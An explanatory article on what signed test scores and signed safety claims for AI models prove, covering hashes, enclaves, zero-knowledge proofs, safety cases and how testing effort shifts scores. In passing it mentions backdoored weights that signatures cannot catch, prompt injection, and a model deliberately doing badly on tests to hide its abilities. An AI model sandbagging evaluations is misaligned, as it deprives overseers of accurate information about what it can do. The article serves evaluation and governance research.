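# Signed test scores and signed safety claims for AI models

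## What does a signature on a claim about an AI model prove?

An attestation is a signed statement that ties an identified signer to a claim about an identified thing. Software companies use attestations to show customers where a program came from and that nobody altered it on the way. Some AI developers now sign their models for the same reason, and researchers and industry groups have proposed also signing claims that a model reached a certain score on a test or is safe for a certain use. The attester is whoever signs the claim, which may be the model's developer or an outside organisation. A downstream reader is anyone or anything that relies on the claim without having run the test, such as a buyer, a regulator or an automated check that controls which models a company's computers may load.

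People want signed claims about AI models because outsiders can't easily check the claims themselves. Many companies keep their models' weights secret. These are the numbers a model acquires in training, and they largely determine what it does. An outsider can send such a model questions over the internet, but repeating a large test that way costs money, and the outsider can't be certain which model answered. Readers therefore have to trust the published score. A signature removes some of the need for trust, but it is easy to overestimate how much.

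### Hashes, signatures and the parts of an attestation

A model reaches its users as a set of files. The largest hold the weights, and others hold settings and the tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces a model reads. A hash function turns the contents of a file of any size into a short string, 64 characters long for the widely used SHA-256. Changing one byte of the file produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 string, so the string can serve as a fingerprint. A model hash is a fingerprint computed this way from the model's files.

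The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an open project in which staff of Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft and other firms write security guidance. For models that consist of many files, its *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends hashing each file, listing the hashes in a manifest and signing the manifest. A hash of that list gives the whole collection a single identifier. Somebody has to decide which files to list, and if the list holds only the weights, anyone can swap the tokenizer or the settings without changing the identifier.

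The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Signing combines the private key with the content to produce a number, the signature, which anyone with the public key can check against the content. The check fails if the content has changed or if a different private key produced the signature. A certificate from a recognised authority links the public key to a named person or company. Keys can leak, so a valid signature shows that somebody with access to the private key signed, but not necessarily the person or company named in the certificate. CoSAI points to short-lived certificates as an emerging standard for this reason.

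An attestation therefore has a subject, a claim about that subject, a signer and a date. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), an individual's draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, gives sample records with a model name, a hash of the weights, an issuer, a timestamp and a signature. The draft has record types for training data, weights, compressed copies of a model, deployments and single outputs, but none for evaluation results.

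For example, a developer might train a model, compute the hash H from its weights, send the model 500 harmful requests and sign the results.

| Part | Content of the invented record |
|---|---|
| Subject | The model with hash H, where H covers the weights only |
| Claim | 0 harmful answers to 500 harmful requests, which were in English, asked once each, without tools and behind the developer's output filter |
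| Signer | The developer |
| Date | 1 June 2026 |

The output filter is a separate program that checks the model's answers and blocks harmful ones, so it is outside H. A bank, also hypothetical, has received this record and wants to use the model as a customer-support agent that reads emails and issues refunds. It needs to know whether the model is safe for that job.

### Three kinds of claim

CoSAI sorts signed claims about a model into three kinds. An integrity claim gives the model's hash, so any change to the files invalidates the claim. A provenance claim describes how the model was made, for instance the training process and data used. Ordinary software has both kinds of claim. Because machine-learning systems are harder to understand from their files and history, CoSAI adds generic property claims, which have the form "model X has property P, as attested by identity A".

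P can be almost any property. CoSAI's example is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. In the developer's invented record, P is "gave 0 harmful answers to 500 harmful requests". The same paper also lists safety, security and bias among the subjects a model's producer may add signed claims about, and P could equally be "is safe for reading customers' emails and issuing refunds". The software that creates and checks the signatures would handle both records the same way.

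A measurement attestation states that a given model obtained a given score on a given evaluation. A safety-property attestation states that a model or system is safe, or safe enough, for a stated use. CoSAI's third category does not distinguish between them, but the difference is large, because a score describes a past result, whereas a safety claim also covers emails that customers have not yet written.

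CoSAI had reasons to keep the category of claims broad. A signing format that could carry only some claims would soon need replacing, and the coalition's charter puts safety outside the scope of its work, so the paper did not need to define what a safety claim should contain. The paper also warns that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness, and says producers should test and document their models as well. The warning is correct, but signed records do not include it.

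### What checking the signature establishes

Suppose the bank downloads the weights and follows CoSAI's procedure. It first checks whether its own policy accepts claims from the signer, then verifies the signature with the signer's public key. Next it hashes the downloaded files and compares each hash with the one in the manifest, rejecting the model if any hash doesn't match. If the record contains other information, such as a score, the bank checks that against its policy too, which might set a threshold the score must exceed.

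A program can do all of this without human help. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose an automated gate that inspects the signed claims accompanying a model, then admits, quarantines or blocks the model. In their example, a team downloads a model from a public repository. The model has no signing identity, and its file format allows hidden code to run when the file loads, so the gate quarantines it and records what is missing. This helps protect against a real kind of attack, and it relies only on facts that a program can look up.

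After these checks, the bank knows that someone with the developer's key signed this claim, that the claim has not changed since, and that the weights on the bank's disk are the ones the claim refers to. The developer would also find it hard to deny later that it made the claim. The date is less certain because the developer fills it in. Sharif recommends an independent timestamping service to guard against manipulated times.

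A signature does not prove that a claim is true. In *Position*, a paper on machine-readable risk records for AI, Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) distinguish integrity from truthfulness. Signed hashes guarantee that nobody has altered the reported values since the signing, but they cannot guarantee that the evaluation used a representative and unmanipulated set of questions. Wasi and colleagues are concerned about developers who disclose the flattering results and omit the rest.

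The signature on the example record would verify even if the result were misleading. The developer could have typed the zero without running any test. It could have tested one model and attached the hash of another, by mistake or on purpose. It could have run the test five times and signed the best run, or picked 500 requests that every model on the market refuses.

A hash also doesn't reveal a fault that was already in the model when somebody computed the hash. Tan and colleagues point out that integrity checks alone cannot rule out a backdoor, a harmful behaviour hidden in the weights that appears only when the input contains a rare trigger. A backdoored model can be hashed and signed like any other, and a valid signature then shows customers that they received the model unchanged, with the backdoor still in it.

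CoSAI relies on reputation to deal with false claims. Readers decide which signers to trust, believe what those signers attest, and stop trusting a signer whose claim turns out to be false. This works when false claims are discovered. A customer who recomputes the hash will immediately expose a false integrity claim, but a false score may never be discovered, because exposing it requires access to the model, the test questions and the money to run them, and few buyers have all three.

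NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to CoSAI. By contrast, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that none of the evaluation services from Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Google cryptographically signs its results, so readers depend on honest and complete reporting. Ansari rates signed, checkable evaluation results as "Requires R&D", meaning roughly five to ten years of further work. That rating concerns what vendors offer. Research prototypes have existed since 2024, and they aim to replace the developer's word that it ran the test with evidence from the run itself.

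### Running the test inside sealed hardware

One source of such evidence is a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a region of a computer that the processor isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operating system and its administrators. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains how an outsider can check which code an enclave has loaded. The processor hashes the code and signs a report containing the hash, using a key whose authenticity can be traced to the manufacturer. The report also includes a fresh number chosen by the outsider, which prevents anyone from passing off an old report as new. Engineers call the hash a "measurement", which in this context does not mean a test score.

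Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built an evaluation protocol on this foundation in *Attestable Audits*. It is for cases where the developer will not hand over its weights and the auditor will not reveal its questions because the developer might train on them. The protocol has three steps.

1. In the optional preparation step, the developer sends its encrypted model to an enclave, which produces a compressed copy, hashes the original and the copy, and publishes an attestation that links the two hashes.
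2. For the audit, a fresh enclave starts and proves to both parties which code it is running. The developer then sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test code and questions. The enclave decrypts everything, runs the test and outputs one overall result. It publishes an attestation that binds the result to the hash of the model and the hash of the test code and data, and this goes into a public log.
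3. When a user later wants to talk to the model, another enclave fetches the logged attestations and loads the model, but stops if the hash does not match. Each answer comes back with an attestation that connects the model, the audit result, the user's prompt and the answer.

If the bank reaches the model over the internet, it has no files to hash, and the developer could serve a cheaper model than the one it tested. A signed score doesn't prevent this, but the last step of the protocol lets the bank check every reply.

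The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion weights, in AWS's enclaves, with each weight compressed to 4 bits so that the model fit into memory. Schnabl and colleagues gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered exam questions, summaries and toxic conversation. The enclave processed 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, compared with 202 for an uncompressed copy on a graphics processor. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 on the graphics processor. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches a different comparison in its table, between an ordinary processor without an enclave and the graphics processor. The enclave accounts for a factor of about 2.2, so most of the extra cost comes from not using graphics hardware. The team expects an overhead of perhaps 5 times once it can use graphics processors with enclave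 support.

Everyone must trust the maker of the hardware, in this case AWS, and researchers have repeatedly broken into enclaves of various makes. The protocol allows the parties to repeat the audit on hardware from several vendors and choose which attestation to believe. That makes a result harder to forge, but it also gives a thief more places to steal the weights or the questions.

The prototype's results show that an attested score is hard to interpret without knowing how it was produced. On the exam questions, the model scored 51.4 percent in the enclave, or 57.4 percent excluding the answers that the scoring program could not read. Both figures come from the same answers, and the protocol would have attested either. On the toxic prompts, a small classifier program labelled 2.4 percent of the replies toxic. The attestation covers only that program's labels from one run. Without the enclave,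 the same compressed model produced 2.0 and 1.7 percent in two other set-ups. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the differences to randomness in how the model picks its words.

What an attestation proves also depends on what its hashes cover. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes enclave attestations that bind an output to the model, the inputs and the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model before any user writes to it. The developer in the invented example would need to run its output filter inside the enclave as part of the hashed code. Otherwise, an attestation of the zero would not identify the filter that helped to produce it.

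### Zero-knowledge proofs of evaluation

A zero-knowledge proof can take the place of trusted hardware. It lets someone prove that a computation on secret data was correct without revealing the data. A zkSNARK is a compact proof of this kind that anyone can check without contacting the prover. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies the technique to model testing.

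In their system, the developer first translates the model into a circuit, a long list of arithmetic constraints that a correct run must satisfy. The developer then runs the test as usual and, for each question x, produces a proof that the output f(x) came from weights W with the hash H(W), while keeping W secret. These proofs can be combined, so for a test with N questions and correct answers y, the developer can publish just one proof, the hash H(W) and the average error, (1/N) Σ |yᵢ − f(xᵢ)|. A reader who checks the proof knows that a model with that hash produced that average on those questions.

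A user who later doubts an answer can challenge the provider to prove that the model with hash H(W) gives that answer to that question. South and colleagues consider a provider that tunes a model for safety, reports the results and then serves the untuned version because it performs better. A challenge after the fact proves slightly less than the enclave does, because it shows only that the provider has a model that can produce the answer. It takes repeated challenges to make it likely that the provider used this model all along.

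In 2024, the obstacle was computing time. The largest language model in the study had 250,000 parameters, about one 32,000th as many as the Llama model in the enclave, and one proof took 2,781 seconds. A language model needs a proof for each token it writes. Later systems, such as zkLLM, handled far larger models. *DiFR* (2025) reports that zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a Llama-2 model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, a text of 2,000 tokens would take about 18 days to prove, plus 23 days of preparatory work. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388.3 seconds for zkLLM on the 7-billion version and offers a protocol that does its own preparatory step in milliseconds. The protocol is faster because it replaces cryptographic assumptions with what the paper calls separability assumptions, so it does not offer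 the same guarantee as zkLLM.

By October 2026 the times had fallen further. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for 13 billion, counting only the model operations that the system covers. Verification takes less than half a second. The paper's procedure also sets an order that the 2024 design lacked. The auditor names the kind of test, the developer commits to a fixed set of weights, and the auditor chooses the texts only after that.

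South and colleagues raised an objection to their own work. A developer could train a model to do well on a known benchmark, prove the score and serve exactly that model. Every check would pass, and the model could still be bad. They concluded that an attestation of this kind is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". If the auditor picks the texts after the developer has committed to the weights, the developer can no longer fit the weights to those texts, which answers part of the objection. The developer can still train for the type of test, which it knows in advance.

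If an enclave or a zero-knowledge proof backed the example record, the bank could be confident that the score of zero came from running this test code on this model with these 500 requests. Neither would show whether the requests were hard, whether the scoring rule recognised harm, or how the model responds to an email requesting a refund.

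## How does a test score differ from a claim that a model is safe?

A signed test score and a signed safety claim can include the same model hash and the same developer's signature, but the full statements have little else in common.

### The two claims in full

A measurement attestation is a statement that the model with hash H scored S on evaluation E at time t under evaluation configuration C. The evaluation configuration is everything besides the model that affects a score, including prompts, tools, computing budget, number of attempts, safeguards and scoring rules. In the hypothetical developer's record, E is the set of 500 requests, S is 0, t is 1 June 2026, and C includes the output filter and the limit of one attempt per request.

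A safety-property attestation has a different form: in use U, with safeguards G and against threat model T, the risk of harm stays below r. Safeguards are measures around or inside a model that prevent harm, such as refusal training, filters, monitoring and access limits. A threat model is the stated assumptions about who or what could cause harm, with what access, skill and resources. For the bank, a complete claim might read as follows, with figures as invented as the bank itself:

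> The bank uses model H to read customers' emails and issue refunds, behind the developer's output filter and with a limit of $200 per refund. Outsiders can send any email but cannot get into the bank's computers. Under these conditions, fewer than 1 email in 100,000 leads to a wrongful refund.

| | Measurement | Safety claim |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | One model in one test set-up | A working system, including the bank's software, limits and customers |
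| Direction in time | Reports a past event | Predicts future ones |
| What would refute it | Evidence that the test did not run as described or gave another result | Wrongful refunds at a rate above r, or a trick that reliably produces them |
| How long it lasts | Stays true of 1 June 2026 | Can become false at any time, even if H stays the same |

The measurement is hard to refute because it commits the developer to little. Someone who repeats the test and gets two harmful answers has not proved the record false, since models choose their words partly at random. The score would still be correct even if the scoring program missed a harmful answer, because the scoring rules are part of C. The safety claim commits its signer to much more. One wrongful refund would not refute it, because r allows for a few, but one reliable trick would, because a fraudster who finds an email that works can send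 it a thousand times.

The safety claim can also stop being valid even if nobody changes the weights. The bank might let the agent do something new, such as change a customer's address. Fraudsters might share a new technique, or the developer might update the filter, which H does not cover.

Both claims include the model and the filter. The filter is part of C in one claim and part of G in the other. The developer's record doesn't include U, T or r, and they can't be calculated from the score, so inferring the safety claim from the record requires adding them as premises.

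### The steps from a score to a safety claim

People usually get from a test score to a safety claim through a series of intermediate claims, each of which sounds only slightly stronger than the one before. The last column of the table gives the premise a reader must accept to move to each row from the one above.

| Claim | In the invented example | Premise it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The model gave 0 harmful answers to 500 requests | The test ran as recorded |
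| Threshold met | The model passes, because the limit was 5 harmful answers | The limit separates acceptable models from unacceptable ones |
| Capability or tendency absent | The model does not help people do harm | The requests resemble those that matter, the scoring recognises harm, and the testers tried hard enough |
| Level of risk | Wrongful refunds will be rare | Harmful answers are how this use goes wrong, fraudsters try nothing that the testers left out, and the bank keeps the same safeguards |
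| Safe for the use | The bank may put the agent to work | The remaining risk is acceptable, and the use stays as described |

A program can reach the second row by comparing the score with a buyer's minimum, but the later steps need judgement. In the example, the argument fails at the step to the fourth row. The 500 requests test whether the model will help someone who asks for something harmful, but a fraudster who writes to the bank asks for a refund, which is an ordinary request that the agent is meant to handle.

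The third row also does not specify which kind of argument is used. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three reasons why a system might not cause a given harm. The system may be incapable of it even without safeguards (an inability argument), existing safeguards may prevent it (a control argument), or the system may be able to cause it but will consistently behave well (a trustworthiness argument).

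The developer's score of zero cannot support an inability argument, because the filter was running. The model may have refused all 500 requests, or it may have written 40 harmful answers that the filter blocked, and the record would look the same either way. The bank can't make an inability argument about refunds, because it is paying for a model that can issue them. It would have to argue from control or trustworthiness, which would require evidence about its own limits and checks.

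*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends that test designers take these steps in the opposite order. Designers would start with the decision the test will inform, then work out the threat model, specific risk scenarios, the capabilities that would make a critical difference to an attacker, and finally the level at which each capability becomes dangerous.

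In the paper's example, an official must decide whether to allow the deployment of an AI system that might help software developers without security training attack critical infrastructure. The official is concerned only about developers who work at the facilities. These insiders already know the place, so help with researching the target from outside matters little. Help with moving from one computer to the next inside the network matters a great deal, and the system reaches the dangerous level if it can help insiders do this with a high probability of evading standard security software. An official worried about outsiders would need a different test.

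Gekker and colleagues also want experts to agree on thresholds during the design phase, so that nobody debates them after seeing the results. They prefer capability thresholds to risk thresholds because experts can more easily agree on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. This preference is sensible for running a test, but it means that "passed" normally refers to the second row of the table. A reader who sees only the signed score cannot tell which decision the threshold was for.

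### From risk model to test result in a cyber safety case

Goemans and colleagues, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute, wrote a safety case template that lays out every step of the argument for one kind of harm, attacks on computer systems. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The template makes an inability argument, the kind developers mostly relied on in 2024. It starts from the conclusion and divides it into narrower claims until a test result can support one of them.

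1. The top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if the developer deploys it. This splits into conventional and novel attacks. Nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has thought of, so the claim about novel attacks rests on monitoring after release, a plan for revising the safety case, and a procedure for taking the model offline quickly.
2. For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. One is a technical non-expert who uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer tests at least the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that a model too weak to help with those is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere.
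3. Testers can't attack a real power station, so they choose proxy tasks that stand in for it. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player must break into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. One set covers discovering weaknesses and another covers exploiting them.
4. The developer sets a threshold for each set of tasks. The model must not raise the non-expert to the level of the next tier of attacker, a "Cybersecurity Apprentice". To know what score corresponds to that level, evaluators need to find out how non-experts and apprentices do with only an internet search to help them.
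5. The developer runs the tests in several set-ups. In some, people work on the tasks with the model's help. In others, the model works as an agent, using tools to solve the tasks with little or no human help. The results should show that the model stays below the threshold in each.

Every step down comes with a side-claim that nothing important has been lost. The developer must show that it has found the relevant risk models, that the proxy tasks and thresholds are good, that the test set-ups match the risk model, and that elicitation was adequate. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through prompting, tools, repeated attempts, compute or further training. Experiments, expert opinion and outside reviews can support these side-claims. The template leaves some of them as unsupported assumptions, including that it has identified every important reason why a test might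 understate a model's ability.

The template also records defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might fail despite the evidence for it. For example, evaluators may have a commercial incentive to pick tasks the model does badly on. Governments keep some methods of attack secret, so the list of risk models may have gaps. A novel attack could cause harm before monitoring can catch it. Developers also have strong incentives to keep a model on the market even when the emergency procedure calls for withdrawing it.

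In this argument, the test score supports one claim at the bottom. If a developer were 95 percent sure of each of eight independent premises, it could be only about 66 percent sure that all eight held (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). The conclusion might still be true if one premise were false, but the argument would no longer show it. Goemans and colleagues treat claims as either true or false and name this as a limitation. They suggest that later work assign probabilities to the claims and propagate those probabilities through the argument.

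The top claim in Goemans and colleagues' template, "no unacceptable risk", contains no number. They thought nobody could reliably evaluate a numerical risk threshold for advanced AI, and that a number would suggest more rigour than the evidence offered. How much risk is acceptable also depends on the system's benefits, so it is a value judgement, which the template takes as given. A signer who writes "safe" has therefore accepted somebody's view of how much risk is acceptable, and a reader with a different view could agree with all the evidence and still reject the claim.

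### Three assumptions behind a reassuring result

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reached a similar list of premises from a more sceptical starting point. They write that developers usually test for dangerous capabilities by identifying ways the model could cause harm, designing proxy tasks for them, and trying to get the model to do the tasks. If the model can't, the developers treat it as safe to deploy. This works only if three assumptions hold.

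In their threat modelling, evaluators have to find every route to harm that an attacker could find and, if the model itself might act harmfully, every route that the model could find.

The proxy tasks must be valid, meaning that a model that fails them must also be unable to do the dangerous task. They aren't valid if a model can do the dangerous task without the skill they test.

Elicitation must be adequate, because testers who don't draw out a model's full ability will wrongly conclude that it is incapable.

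Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify all three assumptions for misuse by people. Evaluators can consult experts on how attackers work and give themselves advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training, while the public gets only monitored access. Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to justify the assumptions for a model that acts harmfully by itself, because it might notice routes to harm that no human has considered or deliberately do badly on the test.

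Attackers have more options than the testers had in the invented test. The testers asked each question once, without tools, and had to get past the filter. A fraudster can email the bank as often as he likes and reword his message after each failure. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without the filter.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that if developers can't justify the assumptions, nobody should infer anything about a model's capabilities beyond the specific tests. They want regulators to require developers to publish the assumptions with a justification, have outside experts review both, and halt development if the justification is inadequate. Goemans and colleagues are more lenient. They concede that some claims in their safety case template could turn out false, but expect even an imperfect safety case to make decisions more rigorous.

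The two papers agree that developers should state the premises, and disagree mainly about what to do when the premises are uncertain. The stricter rule has some merit for signed claims, because a reader of a signed sentence sees only the conclusion, while a reader of a full safety case can see where it is weak and discount it accordingly. If the premises are missing, the claim should be limited to what the test showed.

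### Success shows more than failure

A tester who gets a model to break into a practice system once has shown that it can do so. A tester who fails has shown much less. The reason lies in what "can" means. A model H can do a task X if at least one way of using it gets X done:

can(H, X) = there is some m in M such that H does X when someone uses it in way m

Here M is the set of all ways of using the model within given limits on time, tools and skill. "Cannot" means that every m in M fails. M includes every wording of the prompt, every combination of tools, every number of retries and, for people who have the weights, every kind of further training. One success disproves "cannot", but failures don't prove it by themselves, however many there are, because testers try only a tiny part of M.

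When a test uses a proxy for a dangerous task, a failed test supports safety only if any model that can do the dangerous task can also do the proxy. A passed test supports alarm only if any model that can do the proxy can also do the dangerous task. A proxy can meet one condition without the other. Basic programming, for example, may be necessary for writing an advanced computer virus, but it is far from sufficient.

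Success can also mislead. Gekker and colleagues describe a test in which a model must find a weakness in a piece of code and use it to obtain hidden information. If the code was in the training data, the model may reproduce a solution from memory. If the model can search the internet, it may look up a known weakness, in which case passing the test shows only that it can use other people's discoveries. Cutting off internet access prevents this but makes the test less realistic, because real attackers are online. Success proves that the model did this task under these conditions, but whether it proves a more general ability again depends on the premises.

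A model's failure on a test is still evidence that it lacks the ability, and the evidence is stronger the harder the testers tried to make it succeed. Developers can also leave a margin by setting the threshold well below the level they consider dangerous. Goemans and colleagues recommend this because attackers may have better techniques or training data than the evaluators. The size of the margin should depend on how much a score changes with the testers' effort.

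According to the developer's record, the testers asked for harmful answers 500 times and got none. This proves only that those particular requests failed, whereas a single harmful answer on record would have proved, with few further premises, that someone could obtain harm from this model behind this filter. Much of the reassurance from a result of zero depends on premises that nobody has signed. Developers will naturally prefer to sign reassuring results like this one, even though these are the results for which a signature establishes the least.

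### Can safety belong to a model at all?

The safety claims so far have all named a setting, such as a use or a deployment. An attestation format that ties "safe" to a hash invites signers to leave the setting out, and some researchers think that this produces a meaningless claim. In March 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued, in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, that with a few exceptions one has to specify a context before one can even meaningfully ask whether an AI is safe. (AI Snake Oil was the name of their newsletter.)

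Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The harm is in the linked page or attachment, which the model writing the email has no access to. A developer who wanted a model that could not write phishing emails would have to make it refuse to write any emails. The same problem arises with disinformation, they argue, because a propagandist can have a model summarise true news stories and then add the misleading context himself. They compare making a model that nobody can misuse to making a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

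The bank has the same problem. An email asking for a refund of a duplicate card charge reads the same whether or not the bank charged the customer twice. Training can't teach the model which is true, because the answer is in the customer's account records. Whether the model has access to those records depends on how the bank builds its system.

Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim in two ways. They accept that some content, such as sexual images of children, is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so a model's refusal to produce it matters in every context. They also write mainly about misuse, though they think the argument applies, less strongly, to accidents and to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a text that the model reads. Prompt injection is an obvious danger for an agent that reads strangers' emails, and a model's resistance to it depends partly on its training.

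Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some of their points were important and others incorrect. He wrote that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the surrounding system or deployment setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

The disagreement is smaller than the titles make it look. O'Keefe's summary is about where to put a protection, while Narayanan and Kapoor mostly ask where one can judge whether the protections are good enough. Brakes are part of a car, but whether they are good enough depends on the load and the slope. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that training models to refuse is not useless.

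Inability arguments offer a better objection to the strong version of their view. If a model could not help with a cyberattack under any conditions, it would pose no such risk in any context, and a claim about the hash alone would be both meaningful and useful. But this claim covers all of M and every setting, so it needs more evidence than any other, and a model's failure at a harmful task in one test is weak evidence for it. The claim also covers only the harm it names, and developers can no longer make it once a model becomes capable enough to help cause that harm.

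In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025), McDermid, Jia and Habli, three safety engineers at the University of York, call work on a model's general capabilities and guardrails "upstream" safety, and the assessment of a product in its place of use "downstream" safety. Safety engineering has traditionally been downstream. A humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on its force because it touches frail people who move unpredictably. In a factory, the most important control for the same robot may be a way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance staff approach.

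Engineers sometimes assess a part without knowing where it will go. A standard for cars calls such a part a "safety element out of context". One of the three engineers advised on an electric motor like this, which a carmaker might fit to each wheel, only the rear wheels or the rear axle. McDermid and colleagues report that analysing every possible arrangement is more complex than analysing one actual design. A language model can go into far more products than a motor can.

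Downstream analysis of the bank's agent would start from hazards, the situations that could lead to harm. One established method prompts engineers with words such as "omission", "commission", "too much" and "other than". For refunds, these words suggest that the agent might fail to pay a customer who is owed money, pay one who isn't, pay too much, or pay into the wrong account. The developer's 500 requests cover none of these failures.

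McDermid and colleagues still see a role for upstream work. In their proposed structure, a safety argument about the general-purpose model, backed by test evidence, is one module that supports a separate argument about the system containing the model. They hope upstream tests will reveal types of failure that downstream engineers can then look for in a particular product. They also note that safety engineers may aim for one dangerous failure per million hours or operations, whereas attempts to get around language models' safety training have succeeded tens of percent of the time in tests. Whether such a rate is acceptable depends on the use.

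These positions allow different things over a signature on H:

| Position | What a developer could sign about H alone |
|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | That the model refuses to produce content that is harmful in every context, but not that it is "safe" |
| O'Keefe | That the weights include a particular protection, such as refusal training |
| McDermid and colleagues | An argument about the model's capabilities and failures, for use inside somebody else's argument about a system |

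None of them gives the bank a reason to accept "H is safe for customer support" from a developer who has never seen the bank's refund system. The claim would have to cover that system too.

### Attesting a hash and attesting a property

Computer security researchers have faced a version of this problem before. From around 2003, manufacturers offered a chip for personal computers that could hash the software as the machine started and sign the hashes. A remote party, such as a company selling films online, could use the signed hashes to check what the machine was running before sending it anything.

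In *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* (2004), Sadeghi and Stüble argued that the remote party wants to know whether the machine has some property, such as keeping programs strictly separate from each other, rather than what its hashes are. To learn that from a hash, the remote party would have to analyse every version of every operating system. In practice it would approve a few popular systems and lock out the rest. Each security update would also change the hash, even if the property stayed the same.

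They proposed attesting the property instead. Ideally, a component in the computer would work out from the configuration which properties it had, but Sadeghi and Stüble judged this difficult if not impossible. So they brought in a trusted third party, which examines a configuration and signs a certificate:

cert(sk, S₀, P)

Here sk is the third party's private key, S₀ is the configuration and P is the property. The computer proves that it is running some configuration with a valid certificate for P, and the remote party doesn't need to see the hash. This is close to the generic property claims in CoSAI's guidance for AI models.

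The third party has to judge whether the configuration provides the property, and Sadeghi and Stüble did not cover how to do this in their paper. They also noticed that a property can depend on more than the software. Two machines with identical operating systems can behave differently if their owners enforce different security policies, much as two banks can load the same model weights and set different refund limits.

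The scheme hides a machine's configuration to protect privacy and stop companies from discriminating against unpopular software. Hiding the configuration would be a drawback for AI safety claims, because the meaning of "safe" changes with it. A film seller can rely on a certificate that programs are kept separate, since that property means the same on every machine, but the bank needs to know which model, filter, tools and limits the signer examined.

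Sadeghi and Stüble also wanted the third party to be able to revoke certificates, since a newly discovered bug can undermine a property that seemed secure when the third party certified it. They considered short validity periods a simple but unsatisfying solution. A certificate that the model is safe to issue refunds may need to be revoked if a fraudster discovers a new trick on 2 June, but a record that the model scored 0 out of 500 on 1 June would need to be revoked only if the record itself was wrong.

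## How much does the effort put into a test change the score?

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra, a new OpenAI model, on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score of 62.7 percent. The model scored 99.9 percent when a different program connected it to the games, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The model was the same both times, so signed records of the two results could carry the same model hash.

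The gap came from elicitation. Testers can vary the prompts, the tools, the program that runs the model, the token budget, the number of attempts, further training and staff hours. A signed score depends on these choices, whether or not the record lists them.

### What testers can vary

The prompt is the easiest part of a test to change. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, often tests models on long programming tasks. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) suggests that agents might do moderately better if the prompt encouraged them not to give up early. Tools also matter, because a model that can run code can check immediately whether its program works.

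A scaffold, or harness, is the program that runs a model as an agent. It passes the task to the model, carries out the model's commands and determines how much of the earlier work the model can still see. ARC Prize's standard scaffold lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The other scaffold also preserves the model's reasoning between requests. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two settings kept the model's reasoning and summarised old material when space ran short.

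A better scaffold can also make a test cheaper. Astra's run with the better scaffold cost $18,817 and scored 99.9 percent, while its run with the other scaffold cost about $26,000 and scored 62.7 percent. The model still scored 96.7 percent in the better scaffold with its reasoning effort set to "none". From the amount spent alone, the testers would seem to have tried harder in the run with the lower score.

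Sometimes the scaffold makes little difference. METR compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. It then resampled its results many times to see whether chance could explain the gaps. Claude Code beat METR's simple scaffold in 50.7 percent of the samples, and Codex beat the other METR scaffold in only 14.5 percent. A reader therefore can't correct for an unnamed scaffold by adding a standard number of points.

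The token budget is the amount of text a model may read and write before the testers stop it. The number of attempts is a separate choice. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose every request in the invented developer's test had a 1 in 1,000 chance of drawing a harmful answer each time it was sent. Sending each of the 500 requests once would produce only harmless answers about 61 percent of the time (0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). Sending just one of them 1,000 times would give about a 63 percent chance of at least one harmful answer. *CT0* (2026), which describes a model for cybersecurity work, warns against plotting the best of many attempts on the same axis as a single attempt with a fixed budget.

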